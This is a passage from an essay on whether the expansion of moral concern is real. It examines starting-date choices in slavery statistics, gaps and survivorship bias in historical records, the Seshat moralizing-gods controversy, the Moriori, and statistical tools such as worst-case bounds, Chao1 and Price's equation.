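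None of these rules measures how much each group gained or lost. Ruiz distinguishes the width of the circle, meaning which beings count at all, from its depth, meaning how much weight their interests get. He notes that women almost always counted for something, so most of their gain was in depth. An investigator who scored only beings that entered the circle from outside would have to leave out women, the largest group of people on the list.

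Counting laws would change the result again, because some changes happen without them. Factory farming did not need a law to begin. Slavery in medieval England ended because lords freed their own slaves, not because of an abolition act, so a chart of abolition dates like Huemer's would miss it.

### Slavery and the choice of a starting date

The end of medieval slavery also shows how much the starting date matters. Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, lists some 25,000 slaves in 1086. Bailey's *Slavery in the London Area in 1086* puts this at about a tenth of the people recorded. The true share was probably lower, because the surveyors seem to have counted slaves individually and other peasants by household. Slavery was already declining fast. In the part of Essex nearest London, slaves fell from 17 per cent of those listed in 1066 to 7 per cent in 1086, and within a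 few generations slavery had disappeared from England.

Moral concern may not have contributed much to the decline of slavery in England. Bailey thinks that lords freed their slaves at least as much for economic reasons as for religious or ethical ones. The Church opposed slavery in principle, yet its estates around London had 84 slaves in 1066 and 112 in 1086. The serfdom that followed could be just as harsh. Spicksley (2017), in *Slavery in medieval England*, accepts that slavery declined but argues that it also continued under another name. Serfs, or unfree villeins in English law, still owned nothing, were subject to their lords' will and passed their status to their children.

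Slavery did not decline smoothly elsewhere either. The historian Alice Rio found that servitude varied greatly in early medieval Europe, according to *18.04.06, Rio, Slavery After Rome* (2018), a review of her book. People could sell themselves or their children into servitude for a fixed term, and those who were freed often did not gain full freedom. Southern European towns later revived slavery, chiefly with non-Christian slaves, according to RMBLF's *Publication* (2017), a notice of the same book.

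SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database of slaving voyages, estimates that ships took 12,521,337 captives from Africa between 1501 and 1866, about 3.26 million of them under the British flag. British ships carried none in 1601–25, 832,047 in 1751–75 and none in 1826–50. History Today's *Normans and Slavery* describes Bristol's merchants as leading exporters of English slaves in the late eleventh century, and the city boomed again in the eighteenth on the trade in Africans.

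The table uses the database's totals for all countries. The final period is shorter than the rest because the estimates stop in 1866.

| Start | End | Captives embarked in each period | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1501–25 | 1776–1800 | 13,363 and 2,008,670 | 150 times as many |
| 1701–25 | 1826–50 | 1,088,909 and 1,770,978 | Up by 63 per cent |
| 1776–1800 | 1851–66 | 2,008,670 and 225,609 | Down by 89 per cent |
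| 1501–25 | 1851–66 | 13,363 and 225,609 | 17 times as many |

Histories of abolition tend to begin in the late eighteenth century, when the slave trade was at its peak and almost any later figure would look like progress. Even so, nearly a third of all captives embarked after 1800. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, but ships of other countries, mostly Portuguese and Brazilian, carried more people in 1826–50 than all countries had carried in 1726–50. Those countries abolished the trade later, partly under British pressure. A careful investigator would start as early as the records allow and publish the whole series.

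These figures cover only one kind of slaving. Eltis and Richardson (2022) report in *Overview of the slave trade out of Africa* that about as many captives left Africa by all other routes between the fall of Rome and 1900 as crossed the Atlantic, though the evidence for those routes is weaker. A count of departures also misses people born into slavery, whose numbers could keep growing after the shipments stopped.

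A defender of moral progress can argue that Europeans had never given Africans much moral consideration and, before the Atlantic trade, had only lacked the ships and plantations. Others make a similar argument about factory farming. The argument has some merit. One explanation that Spicksley mentions for the medieval decline of slavery is that enslaving fellow Christians became unthinkable, which would have protected very few Africans. But if attitudes to outsiders barely changed until the eighteenth century, the long widening of moral concern is really a single change over the past 250 years, and slavery no longer supports Huemer's argument that values have moved in the same direction for many centuries.

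### What an observer in 1750 would have concluded

The dialogue on Slate Star Codex raises the same problem for Huemer. One speaker says that the West barely colonised before about 1450, then colonised constantly for five hundred years, and has been decolonising for only about fifty. If Huemer had lived in 1750, she asks, wouldn't he have concluded that the moral arc bends toward colonialism, and that colonialism was therefore objectively right?

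The slave trade would have fitted this conclusion well. According to SlaveVoyages estimates, the number of captives had risen in each of the previous four quarter-centuries, from 315,050 in 1626–50 to 1,471,725 in 1726–50.

The other speaker in the dialogue replies that today's changes form a coherent pattern, because emancipation, free speech, women's rights and decolonisation all go in the same moral direction. But colonies, plantations and slave ships formed a coherent pattern too, and a supporter of empire could easily have described them as parts of one civilising project. A better reply is that the colonised never came to share their rulers' view of empire, whereas many people have adopted liberal values willingly. The strength of this reply depends a good deal on a separate question, which is how many of them did so without copying or coercion.

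Huemer can also point out that he has more history to go on than anyone had in 1750, but he doesn't have a longer record for every trend he cites. By 1750 Europeans had been acquiring colonies for three centuries, while his figures for the spread of democracy start in 1800 and cover little more than two centuries.

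## Estimating what the surviving records leave out

Extending the record beyond Huemer's two centuries of democracy means relying on older evidence, and there isn't much of it. Most societies never wrote anything down. In those that did, few people could write, and most of what they wrote has since rotted or burned. Nobody can recover that testimony, but an investigator can ask whose it probably was and estimate how much is missing. (Societies that vanished along with their values need a separate correction.)

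### How silences enter history

In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) starts from the two meanings of "history", what happened and what people say happened. In a passage quoted in Overland's *Silencing the past* (2020), he names four moments at which silences come between the two: when people make sources, when they make archives, when they make narratives, and when they look back and decide which events were significant.

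One of Trouillot's main examples is the Haitian Revolution, the most successful slave revolt in history, which the West long failed to acknowledge. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against their owners, and within two years French officials there had abolished slavery. Few of the rebels could write, so most of the sources are letters and reports by planters, soldiers and officials, which governments and wealthy families had reasons to archive. Historians worked from these archives, and for a long time general histories of the age of revolutions had chapters on America and France but little on Haiti.

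Modest differences in survival at each stage compound. Suppose a planter's opinion has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of the four stages and a slave's opinion has a 50 per cent chance. About 66 per cent of the planters' opinions reach the reader (0.9⁴), but only 6 per cent of the slaves' (0.5⁴). The planters have a tenfold advantage overall, though their advantage at each stage is less than twofold.

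Gaps in the records can distort claims about moral change because the people missing from them often disagreed with those who left records. If historians know mainly what slaveholders thought, the past will look more united in favour of slavery than it was, and the later change of mind will look bigger. But the missing people can't all be counted as opponents of slavery, because someone could hate being enslaved without rejecting slavery itself, and some free people of colour in Saint-Domingue owned slaves.

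### What the defeated write

Defeated peoples write history too, and the German historian Reinhart Koselleck argued that they often understand it better. Winners tend to see their success as the natural result of what came before, while losers have to work out why their expectations were wrong, which leads them to causes that nobody had noticed. Thucydides wrote his history of the war between Athens and Sparta after Athens exiled him for failing to save a city. Polybius, who explained the rise of Rome, was a Greek the Romans had taken there as a hostage.

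The losing side's account sometimes becomes the popular one. After the American Civil War, defeated Southerners promoted a story of a noble cause that had little to do with slavery, and that story influenced American schoolbooks for decades.

So losing a war does not by itself silence anyone. But Thucydides was a general, Polybius came from a leading political family, and the Southerners had publishers. They lost power but kept their education and their readers. Koselleck's argument is much less reassuring about people who had neither to begin with, including most of those the moral circle is supposed to have expanded to cover.

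### A dispute over moralizing gods

Researchers recently drew a conclusion about moral change from a large historical database, but it depended on how they had treated gaps in the data. They were studying belief in moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging one another and not just for neglecting a sacrifice. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, this belief helped strangers cooperate and so allowed societies to grow large.

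Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, using Seshat, a database of past societies. They used records of 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, and combined 51 measures, such as population and levels of government, into a complexity score from 0 to 1. In the 12 regions with scores from both before and after the first evidence of moralizing gods, complexity grew more than five times as fast before that evidence as after it. Moralizing gods tended to appear only once a society had passed about a million people. The researchers concluded that big societies came before moralizing gods.

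They considered whether earlier beliefs had gone unrecorded, but thought this unlikely because in 9 of the 12 regions people had been writing for an average of 400 years before the first evidence of moralizing gods. That is a fair argument if the early texts that survive are the kind that would mention such gods, rather than mostly tax lists and inventories.

In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues examined the data and code used by Whitehouse and colleagues. Of the 801 observations on moralizing gods, each covering one region in one century, the database had marked 490, or 61 per cent, as unknown. Whitehouse and colleagues had converted all of these to "absent" without reporting it in their article. Most of the unknowns came from smaller societies. In the supplement to an earlier draft, Beheim and colleagues add that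 only 12 observations were known absences. Of the 390 observations with a complexity score below 0.4, 382 were unknown.

The supplement also works out what the conversion implies. If none of the unknown cases had moralizing gods, then every case that did have them must be among the known ones:

$$P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{present}) = 1$$

This assumes that any belief in moralizing gods would end up in the database. For that to happen, people had to hold the belief, and it had to concern the kinds of wrongdoing that the researchers had chosen to count. Someone had to write it down in enough detail, the text had to survive, modern scholars had to understand it, and a research assistant had to find their work. Each step can make the first recorded date later than the true one. Fewer steps are needed to record social complexity, because archaeologists can infer it from buildings and coins.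 Even if moralizing gods and complex societies had developed at the same time, the gods would have appeared later in the database.

When Beheim and colleagues removed the unknown cases, the estimated probability of moralizing gods in societies far below a million people rose to about what it had previously been at that threshold. When they instead kept the original method but moved each first appearance back one century, the smallest unit of time in the data, the main result reversed, and complexity grew faster after the gods appeared. Their statistical model estimates that the gods probably emerged 600 to 1,400 years before the first record of them. I would not rely on those dates, because the data include only 12 known absences, too few to show much about when a belief was absent.

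In six of the 12 regions, the first record of moralizing gods coincides with the arrival of conquerors or missionaries whose own religion was well documented. The database also assigned conquered regions the conqueror's population. According to the supplement, the recorded population of the Deccan, in southern India, was 20,000 in 400 BC, 18 million a century later and 20,000 again a century after that. The region's sudden jump in complexity, just before its first record of moralizing gods, reflected a brief period of imperial rule. In Hawai'i, the first record dates from when Europeans arrived and wrote down what Hawaiians believed, although comparisons with other Polynesian peoples suggest that such beliefs were older.

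Outsiders' records can also be hostile. The supplement quotes a missionary who described the Abipón of Paraguay as "slow, dull, and stupid" and incapable of forming any idea of a creator. Two older databases, which anthropologists have used for decades, list the Abipón as having no high god, partly because of his account.

### The reply, the retraction and the later analyses

In *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, Patrick Savage replied for the Seshat team that moving the dates earlier made no sense in the six regions where historians know how the gods arrived. Zoroastrianism was not in what is now Pakistan a century before the Persian Empire brought it, and Buddhism was not in Japan before people brought it there. In the other six regions, he found that a shift of 100 years reversed none of the results, 300 years reversed two, and 500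 years reversed three.

Savage is right about when those religions arrived, but the date Buddhism reached Japan does not show whether people there already believed in some other power that punished wrongdoing. For most of these regions, the database had no information either way. In the published version of their critique, Beheim and colleagues dropped all six regions that had experienced conquest or missionary activity. In the rest, complexity grew at much the same rate in the seven centuries before and after the gods appeared, and shifting the dates by 300 years again put the gods first.

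Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the article in July 2021. They accepted that they should have labelled some cases "absent" or "inferred absent" from the start, instead of converting unknowns during the analysis. They did not accept that their conclusion was wrong, and they rebuilt the data to test it again.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, replaced the yes-or-no measure with seven features, such as whether punishment fell on the guilty person or on the whole group. Where they had good evidence that a feature was absent at one date, they inferred that it was also absent earlier, unless there were signs of rapid cultural change. They also ran the analysis without the uncertain cases. Strongly moralizing religion still came, on average, about 300 years after societies became highly complex. Neither religion nor complexity seemed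 to cause the other, and warfare and farming appeared to drive both.

Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, likewise reported that the original finding stood. Turchin, in *Big Gods and Big Societies*, called the outcome a "decisive rejection" of the hypothesis. Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, called the matter unresolved and objected that inferred absences had replaced most missing values. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Big Gods and big science*, answered that specialists had reviewed these inferences and that hundreds of pages of notes explained them.

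The notes rebut the charge that the team simply filled in blanks, but some inferences cover very long periods. For Latium, the region around Rome, Seshat Databank's *Moralizing Supernatural Concern and Punishment* infers that morality was not the main concern of religion from 3600 to 510 BC. The evidence includes the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest law code, which dates from after that period. The inference may be correct, but it projects a few late texts back more than three thousand years.

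The new coding also partly supports the critics. Turchin and colleagues report that, of the 27 local religions on which the specialists reached a verdict, 16 had limited moralizing punishment and two had a high level of it. Hawai'i is now coded as having some from AD 1000, long before Europeans arrived. The later work makes a reasonable case that religions centred on morality came late, and that moralizing gods did not make societies complex. But the idea that hardly anyone in a small society feared divine punishment for wronging a neighbour looks much weaker than it did in 2019.

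### Worst-case bounds

An investigator can avoid guessing about missing cases by calculating the result under the two most extreme assumptions. Suppose that records exist for 39 per cent of past societies and that 80 per cent of those show some trait. If none of the unrecorded societies had the trait, its true share is

$$0.39 \times 0.80 \approx 0.31$$

If all the unrecorded societies had it, the share is 0.31 + 0.61 = 0.92. The true share must therefore lie between 31 and 92 per cent, provided that the records are accurate. Reporting a single figure of 80 per cent assumes that the unrecorded societies resembled the recorded ones. Reporting 31 per cent assumes that none of the unrecorded societies had it, which is the assumption that undermined the 2019 article.

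The same sum works on the data in that article. The limits below hold however the eight known cases among the small societies divide.

| Complexity score | Observations | Unknown | Lowest possible share with moralizing gods | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 390 | 382 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 and above | 411 | 108 | 71% | 99% |

The observations alone cannot establish whether moralizing gods became more or less common as societies grew. They could have gone from non-existent in small societies to nearly universal in larger ones, or from universal to somewhat less common.

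Outside evidence, of the kind Wald had about his bombers, can narrow the bounds. The supplement cites a database of Austronesian peoples, who live mainly in South-East Asia and the Pacific. In it, 27 of 74 politically simple societies, or about 36 per cent, had moralizing gods. If the unknown small societies were similar, moralizing gods would still have been more common in larger societies, but the rise would have started from about a third instead of nearly zero. Austronesian societies are not a random sample of small societies, so a careful investigator would try other figures.

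Some claims of moral progress hold even if all the missing evidence goes against them. Suppose historians know the attitudes of 39 per cent of past societies to some liberal value, and that only 10 per cent of those societies accepted it. The true share was then between 4 and 65 per cent, depending on how many of the unrecorded societies accepted it. If 95 per cent of today's societies are on record and 90 per cent of those accept the value, today's share is between 86 and 91 per cent. The ranges don't overlap, so the value must have spread. But if historians know the attitudes of only 5 per cent of past societies, which would be a generous estimate for most of human history, the upper limit for the past rises above 95 per cent and we can no longer conclude that the value spread.

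### Estimating how many works are lost

Worst-case bounds require knowing how many cases are missing. When nobody knows that, ecologists have a method that sometimes helps. They often need to estimate how many species live in a forest when they have seen only some of them, and the statistician Anne Chao found that the rarest sightings carry much of the information. If *f*₁ species turned up exactly once and *f*₂ turned up exactly twice, the Chao1 estimate of the number never seen is

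$$f_0 \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

For books, each work counts as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. If 40 works survive in one copy and 20 in two, the estimated number of lost works is 40² ÷ (2 × 20) = 40. If a total of 100 works survive, there were once about 140, of which about 71 per cent survive. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies such methods to music, calls this percentage coverage.

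The intuition is that a work with one surviving copy came close to disappearing, so a large number of such works suggests that many others did disappear. The formula follows exactly in a simple case. Suppose there were *N* works, each leaving λ surviving copies on average, with chance alone deciding the rest. The expected numbers of works with no copies, one copy and two copies are then *N*e^(−λ), *N*λe^(−λ) and *N*λ²e^(−λ)/2. Putting the last two into the formula gives

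$$\frac{(N\lambda e^{-\lambda})^2}{N\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}} = N e^{-\lambda}$$

which is the expected number of lost works.

*Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp, Chao and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to medieval stories of heroism and chivalry, such as the romances about King Arthur, in English, French, Dutch, German, Irish and Icelandic. It estimates that nearly a third of the works and more than 90 per cent of the manuscripts are lost, according to Hyperallergic's *Over 90% of Medieval Manuscripts Have Been Lost, Study Says*. Survival varied greatly between languages (University of Antwerp, *How much medieval literature did we lose?*).

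Part of the explanation is evenness, the team's term for how equally the copies were spread among the works. Suppose 100 works have 2,000 copies between them, and each copy has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. If every work has 20 copies, about 12 works disappear. If ten popular works have 155 copies each and the other 90 have five each, about 53 disappear. An unpopular opinion can therefore drop out of the record without anyone trying to suppress it. *Forgotten books* found that island literatures were unusually even, which helped protect them.

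Chao1 tends to underestimate losses when some works had much worse chances of survival than others. Suppose the simple case above, with λ = 1 and 40 lost works, also included 100 works by a persecuted sect, with an average of 0.1 surviving copies each. About 90 of the sect's works would be lost, bringing the true loss to about 130, but the formula would give 59. The estimate is too low because it is based on counts of surviving works, and few of the sect's works survived.

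*On the transmission of texts* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by simulating how scribes copied manuscripts and how the copies perished. The simulation put the survival of works at 40 to 50 per cent, for a body of works where Chao1 had put it at no more than 53.5 per cent. The estimated survival of manuscripts fell from 5.4 per cent to about 1 per cent. When the researchers applied Chao1 to their simulated texts, where they knew the true losses, it overstated the survival of works by a factor of two, so its estimates of loss are best read as minimums.

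Neither method can show whether the lost societies or authors held different values. Forty missing romances might have praised knights, as the surviving ones do, or mocked them. Judging which is more likely requires knowing why the works disappeared. An accidental fire destroys approved and forbidden books alike, whereas monks who recopy only the books they approve of will slowly lose the others. Either process could leave 40 works in one copy and 20 in two, so those counts can't show which one occurred.

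## Allowing for societies that were conquered, absorbed or destroyed

When a society disappears, its values can disappear too, even if someone wrote them down. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of mainland New Zealand, came close to disappearing, and their case is unusually well documented. Centuries ago, an ancestor named Nunuku Whenua ended a war among the islands' tribes by forbidding them ever to fight again. According to Te Ara, the New Zealand government's online encyclopedia, he backed the rule with a curse: "May your bowels rot the day you disobey." The Moriori kept this law, and their society had few differences of rank and no slaves.

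In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed to the Chatham Islands on a British ship, expecting little resistance. The Moriori welcomed and fed them, as their custom required. When the newcomers began walking the land to claim it, some Moriori wanted to fight, but the elders Torea and Tapata urged them to keep Nunuku's law. According to the historical summary in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*, the newcomers then attacked the Moriori in their villages, killed about 300 of them, or one in six, and enslaved the rest. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* adds that the Moriori were later proud that they had not killed a single invader.

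At least 2,000 Moriori lived on the islands before Europeans arrived in 1791. By 1862 there were 101, and by 1901 there were 31. The killings caused a small part of this fall. Many more died in captivity, some from disease and some from a despair they called *kongenge*. Others left after losing their land. In 1870 a colonial court awarded more than 97 per cent of the islands to Māori claimants, giving particular weight to conquest. The Moriori had argued from ancestral occupation and from their own law, under which conquest gave no right to land.

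Britain legislated against slavery in most of its empire in 1833 and annexed the Chatham Islands in 1842. But officials did nothing for the enslaved Moriori until the late 1850s, and in 1862 the Moriori wrote that they were still slaves. A chart of abolition dates like Huemer's would put the end of slavery there at least twenty years too early.

The Moriori were Polynesians who shared their ancestry with the Māori, but the state's *School Journal* taught later generations of New Zealand children, in 1916 and 1946, that they were an inferior race whom the Māori had driven out of the mainland. According to New Zealand Geographic's *Moriori, a pride reborn*, some Māori who rejected the story about the mainland went on to deny that the Moriori had ever existed. When Tommy Solomon died in 1933, newspapers announced that the Moriori were extinct, although many had living descendants. Te Tari Whakatau,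 the government office for Māori settlements, reports 872 adults and 860 children on the register of a Moriori trust.

The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and the Māori, officially corrected the earlier account in 2001. It found that the Crown had breached the treaty by failing to stop the slavery, and it recommended compensation, as Verdon reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. The 2021 Act contains an apology for that failure, for the loss of the land and for the school lessons. Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, the present-day Ngāti Mutunga of the islands, questioned the accuracy of the new account, according to a committee's report on the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*. The committee kept the text because it considered it an accurate summary of what the Moriori and the Crown had agreed. In a statement published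 by Scoop (2020), the Moriori negotiator Maui Solomon rejected the word "conquered", saying that his people had chosen peace and never broken their own law.

Nobody knows whether fighting would have saved the Moriori, but the invaders came partly because they expected no resistance. A value that Huemer would count as liberal therefore probably helped to destroy the society that held it. A survey of the world's societies in 1900 would almost certainly have missed the Moriori, and their absence would have made the average attitude to killing look slightly worse, even though their own views had not changed. But the law of peace had served them well for centuries and failed only when people who did not share it arrived. One case cannot show how often nonviolence leads to a society's destruction, and this one is famous because it is so extreme.

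### Farmers and egalitarian foragers

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, thinks that something similar happened on a far larger scale when farming spread. He relies on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's review of studies of nomadic hunter-gatherers. Cofnas reports that in every such society on record, men refused to take orders from other men, and hunters had to share large game with the whole group. Boehm's explanation is that men who would otherwise have been subordinates banded together against anyone who tried to dominate them, which he calls a reverse dominance hierarchy. Chimpanzees live under a dominant male, and the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans probably did too.

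On this account, equality among men began a couple of hundred thousand years ago and lasted until people settled down. Farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, supported much larger populations and produced enough surplus food to feed soldiers, toolmakers and officials. Larger populations needed more layers of command. Cofnas cites a study of six empires that found one more level of hierarchy for each tenfold rise in population. Farmers exterminated or absorbed the foragers they met nearly everywhere. They won because they had armies, not because anyone found hierarchy attractive, and the average early farmer was probably worse off than the average forager.

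If Cofnas is right, Huemer is wrong that illiberal views dominated most of human history, at least if history is measured in years. He may still be right if it is measured in people, because farming populations were so much larger. Inequality among men would have been high among our ape ancestors, low among foragers and high again under farming. The modern trend toward equality would then be partly a return to how foragers lived. Writing appeared only after hierarchy did, so historians who start with the first written records start when inequality was already high again, and see mostly improvement.

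The return is only partial because forager equality had narrow limits. Women usually had less say than men, and their treatment varied. Outsiders often got no consideration, so in Ruiz's terms the foragers' moral circle was deep but not wide. Cofnas quotes estimates that war caused between 8 per cent of male deaths (among the Gebusi of New Guinea) and 59 per cent (among the Jivaro of South America), but both peoples also grow crops, so they are weak evidence about foragers.

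The evidence about early foragers also comes from societies that survived. Anthropologists made these studies mostly in the twentieth century, long after farmers had taken the best land. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, point out that the !Kung of the Kalahari and the Shoshone of the American Great Basin, two favourite models for early human life, lived in poor environments and found food in ways unlike any known from the Ice Age. Big-game hunters on richer land probably had larger and more complex societies. Peoples on the north-west coast of North America, where fish were plentiful, had nobles and slaves though they never farmed. Foragers like these may once have been common, in which case the spread of farming removed hierarchical societies as well as egalitarian ones.

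### How often societies disappear

Estimates of how often societies disappear are rare, and the best known come from New Guinea. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, by Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995), collected anthropologists' reports of wars between clans there. Turchin writes in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that they found the share of clans disappearing in each generation ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent across different peoples, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Among the Mae Enga, where about 35 per cent of men died from causes related to war, 18 per cent of clans disappeared every 25 years.

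Most members of a defeated clan survived, so these rates are less catastrophic than they sound. Survivors fled to relatives in other clans and joined those clans. Whole language groups disappeared much less often, and New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. If values differ mainly between language groups and hardly at all between neighbouring clans, the end of a clan removes almost no variation in values. Turchin contrasts New Guinea's mountains and forests with the Eurasian steppe, where speakers of Iranian languages, then of Turkic and Mongolic languages, and finally Russians spread over thousands of kilometres. Expansions on this scale can eliminate a whole culture.

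The clan figures also limit how fast selection can work. Suppose that one clan in ten has a value that protects it completely, that the others vanish at the median rate, and that surviving clans of both kinds are equally likely to split and fill the gaps. The ratio of protected to unprotected clans then rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.833, or 1.2, in each generation. Before nine clans in ten have the value, the ratio must go from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase:

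$$\frac{\ln 81}{\ln 1.2} \approx 24 \text{ generations}$$

That is about 600 years, even on the assumption that only this value affects survival. Soltis and his colleagues estimated 500 to 1,000 years for the spread of a single trait. Selection among societies (a change in the world's average values because some societies grow and others vanish) could therefore have changed values a great deal since farming began. But it is too slow to explain most of the changes on Huemer's list. Britain and Brazil both abolished slavery without anybody replacing the British or the Brazilians, and modern states vanish far less often than clans did.

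### Separating selection from changes of mind

The American geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides the change in any average into a part due to selection and a part due to change within the things that survive. Let *x* be a society's score on some value, Δ*x* the change in that score over a period, and *w* the number of successor societies it leaves at the end. A society that vanishes has *w* = 0, and one that splits in two has *w* = 2. The new average weights each society's new score by its number of successors. Subtracting the old average gives

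$$\Delta \bar{x} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, x)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\overline{w\,\Delta x}}{\bar{w}}$$

where a bar means an average over the original societies. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *x*), is positive if societies with high scores tend to leave more successors. The second term is the average change within societies, again weighted by successors.

Suppose ten societies differ in how equally they treat people. Five score 0.6 and each split in two, and five score 0.4 and vanish. The average number of successors (*w*) is 1 and the old average score (*x*) is 0.5. The average of *w* times *x* is (5 × 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0 × 0.4) ÷ 10 = 0.6, so the covariance is 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. The world's average score has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, although nobody in any society changed their mind.

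| What happens to the ten societies | Selection among societies | Change within societies | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers double, low scorers vanish, no score changes | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| The same, but each survivor's score falls by 0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| All ten survive and every score rises by 0.1 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Low scorers double, high scorers vanish, each survivor's score rises by 0.2 | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

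In the second case, the world's average improves while every surviving society gets worse. In the last case, people's values improve twice as much as the average does, because conquest removed the societies that had been ahead. The total change in the average is the same in three of the four cases, so a chart of the world's average values cannot distinguish those three.

The split between selection and changes of mind also depends on whether one counts societies or people. Suppose the five low-scoring societies lost a war instead of dying out, all their members joined the winning societies and adopted their values, and the enlarged societies then divided. If we count societies, the whole rise of 0.1 is still due to selection. If we count people, selection contributes nothing, because everybody survived. The whole rise is due to changes of mind, since half the people now score 0.2 more than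 before. Counting people seems more natural after a New Guinea clan war, when most of the losers lived on in other clans.

But Singer, when he wrote about reasoning, was hardly describing people who change their minds after losing a war. Force can matter inside a society too. In his thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) argues that powerful majorities imposed the first moral norms on everybody else. Price's second term includes any change within a society, whether people reached it by argument, by imitation or under threat.

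To use the equation on real history, an investigator needs scores for the societies that vanished, and these are usually missing. Worst-case bounds help here, as they did with missing records. If the five survivors began at 0.6 and the five lost societies could have had any score from 0 to 1, the original average was between 0.3 and 0.8. Selection then contributed between −0.2 and +0.3, so without outside evidence the investigator cannot tell whether it raised or lowered the average.

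### One lineage seen from inside

People observe history from within a lineage, a line of societies linked by inherited institutions and ideas, rather than from outside with a random sample of societies. They can look back on their lineage's past only if it has survived. This alone can make a value seem to rise even when nothing was pushing it up.

Suppose *x* measures how fairly the members of a society treat one another, and the society collapses, ending its lineage, if *x* reaches zero. Each century *x* is equally likely to rise or fall by *s*, so it has no overall tendency to do either. As in any fair game, the chance of reaching some far higher value before zero is proportional to the current *x*, so a lineage at 2 is twice as likely to last for a very long time as one at 1.

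Among lineages that do last, upward steps must therefore be overrepresented. A step up multiplies the chance of lasting by (*x* + *s*)/*x*, and a step down multiplies it by (*x* − *s*)/*x*. Each step had a probability of one half to begin with, so the average step among lasting lineages is

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{x+s}{x} - \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{x-s}{x} = \frac{s^2}{x}$$

With *x* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, three-quarters of the first steps in lasting lineages go up, and the average rise is 0.25 per century. A historian of one of these lineages would find steady moral improvement and might look for its cause in preaching or philosophy, even though each step was equally likely to go up or down.

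The typical size of the effect follows from the average of *x*². Each century adds 2*s*² (2*x* times the average step) and *s*² (the square of the step), for a total of 3*s*², or 0.75. The average starts at 1, so after four centuries it is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4. Its square root, the root-mean-square value of *x*, has doubled from 1 to 2.

This doubling applies to lineages that last indefinitely. An observer in the fourth century knows only that the lineage has lasted so far, which is a weaker condition. Four coin tosses can fall in 16 ways, 6 of which take *x* to zero at some point. The 10 surviving lineages have an average *x* of 1.6 and a root-mean-square value of 1.73. With the 6 dead lineages counted as zeros, the average over all 16 is exactly 1, the starting value.

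The last result gives a quick check on how much of a trend survival could explain. If a quantity cannot fall below zero and its average over all lineages has not changed, the survivors' average can be at most the starting value divided by the share that survived. Survival alone can therefore double the average only if at least half the lineages ended. If nine in ten survived, it can raise the average by at most about 11 per cent.

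Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Stephen Ross (1995) analysed this bias in stock markets in *Survival*. Economists had long struggled to explain why American shares earned so much more than safe bonds, but they were studying a market that had survived. The Russian exchanges closed in 1917 and investors lost everything. More than half the exchanges that existed at the start of the twentieth century had at least one long break in trading, usually because of war or nationalisation. Philippe Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) compared 39 markets in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*. American share prices rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, while the median for the other countries was 0.8 per cent.

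Other economists doubt that survival explains most of the American result. Haitao Li and Yuewu Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, showed that the bias is small unless a market's long-term survival was very unlikely. The same applies to societies. The possible bias over the past 10,000 years is very large, because most forager bands of that time have no separate successors today. It is smaller for the period since 1900, because most states that existed then still have recognisable successors.

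The timing of moral change also counts against this explanation. The apparent drift, *s*²/*x*, shrinks as *x* grows. In the example, the root-mean-square value takes 4 centuries to go from 1 to 2 and another 16 to go from 2 to 4. Survival should therefore make progress look fast at first and slow later, as Brown and his colleagues also found for share prices. The moral gains that Huemer and Sauer describe came mostly in the past few centuries, so the survival of lineages cannot be their main cause.

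### Whether survival depends on the values

Both calculations require survival to depend on the values measured. If volcanoes destroy societies regardless of how those societies treat people, the survivors' average should be the same as that of the destroyed societies, apart from chance, and the covariance in Price's equation is about zero. In the lineage example, a society at 2 would be no more likely to last than one at 1, so upward steps would not be overrepresented. If five of ten societies were destroyed at random, the chance of losing the five lowest scorers would be 1 in 252.

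Even when groups die out at random, the surviving groups can end up with similar customs. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity in the Paleolithic* describes a simulation in which small groups often die out, whatever their customs. Frequent extinctions reduced the variety of customs as much as very accurate copying would have. Someone who found the same customs everywhere might infer that people had converged on them for good reasons, even though the alternatives had disappeared by chance.

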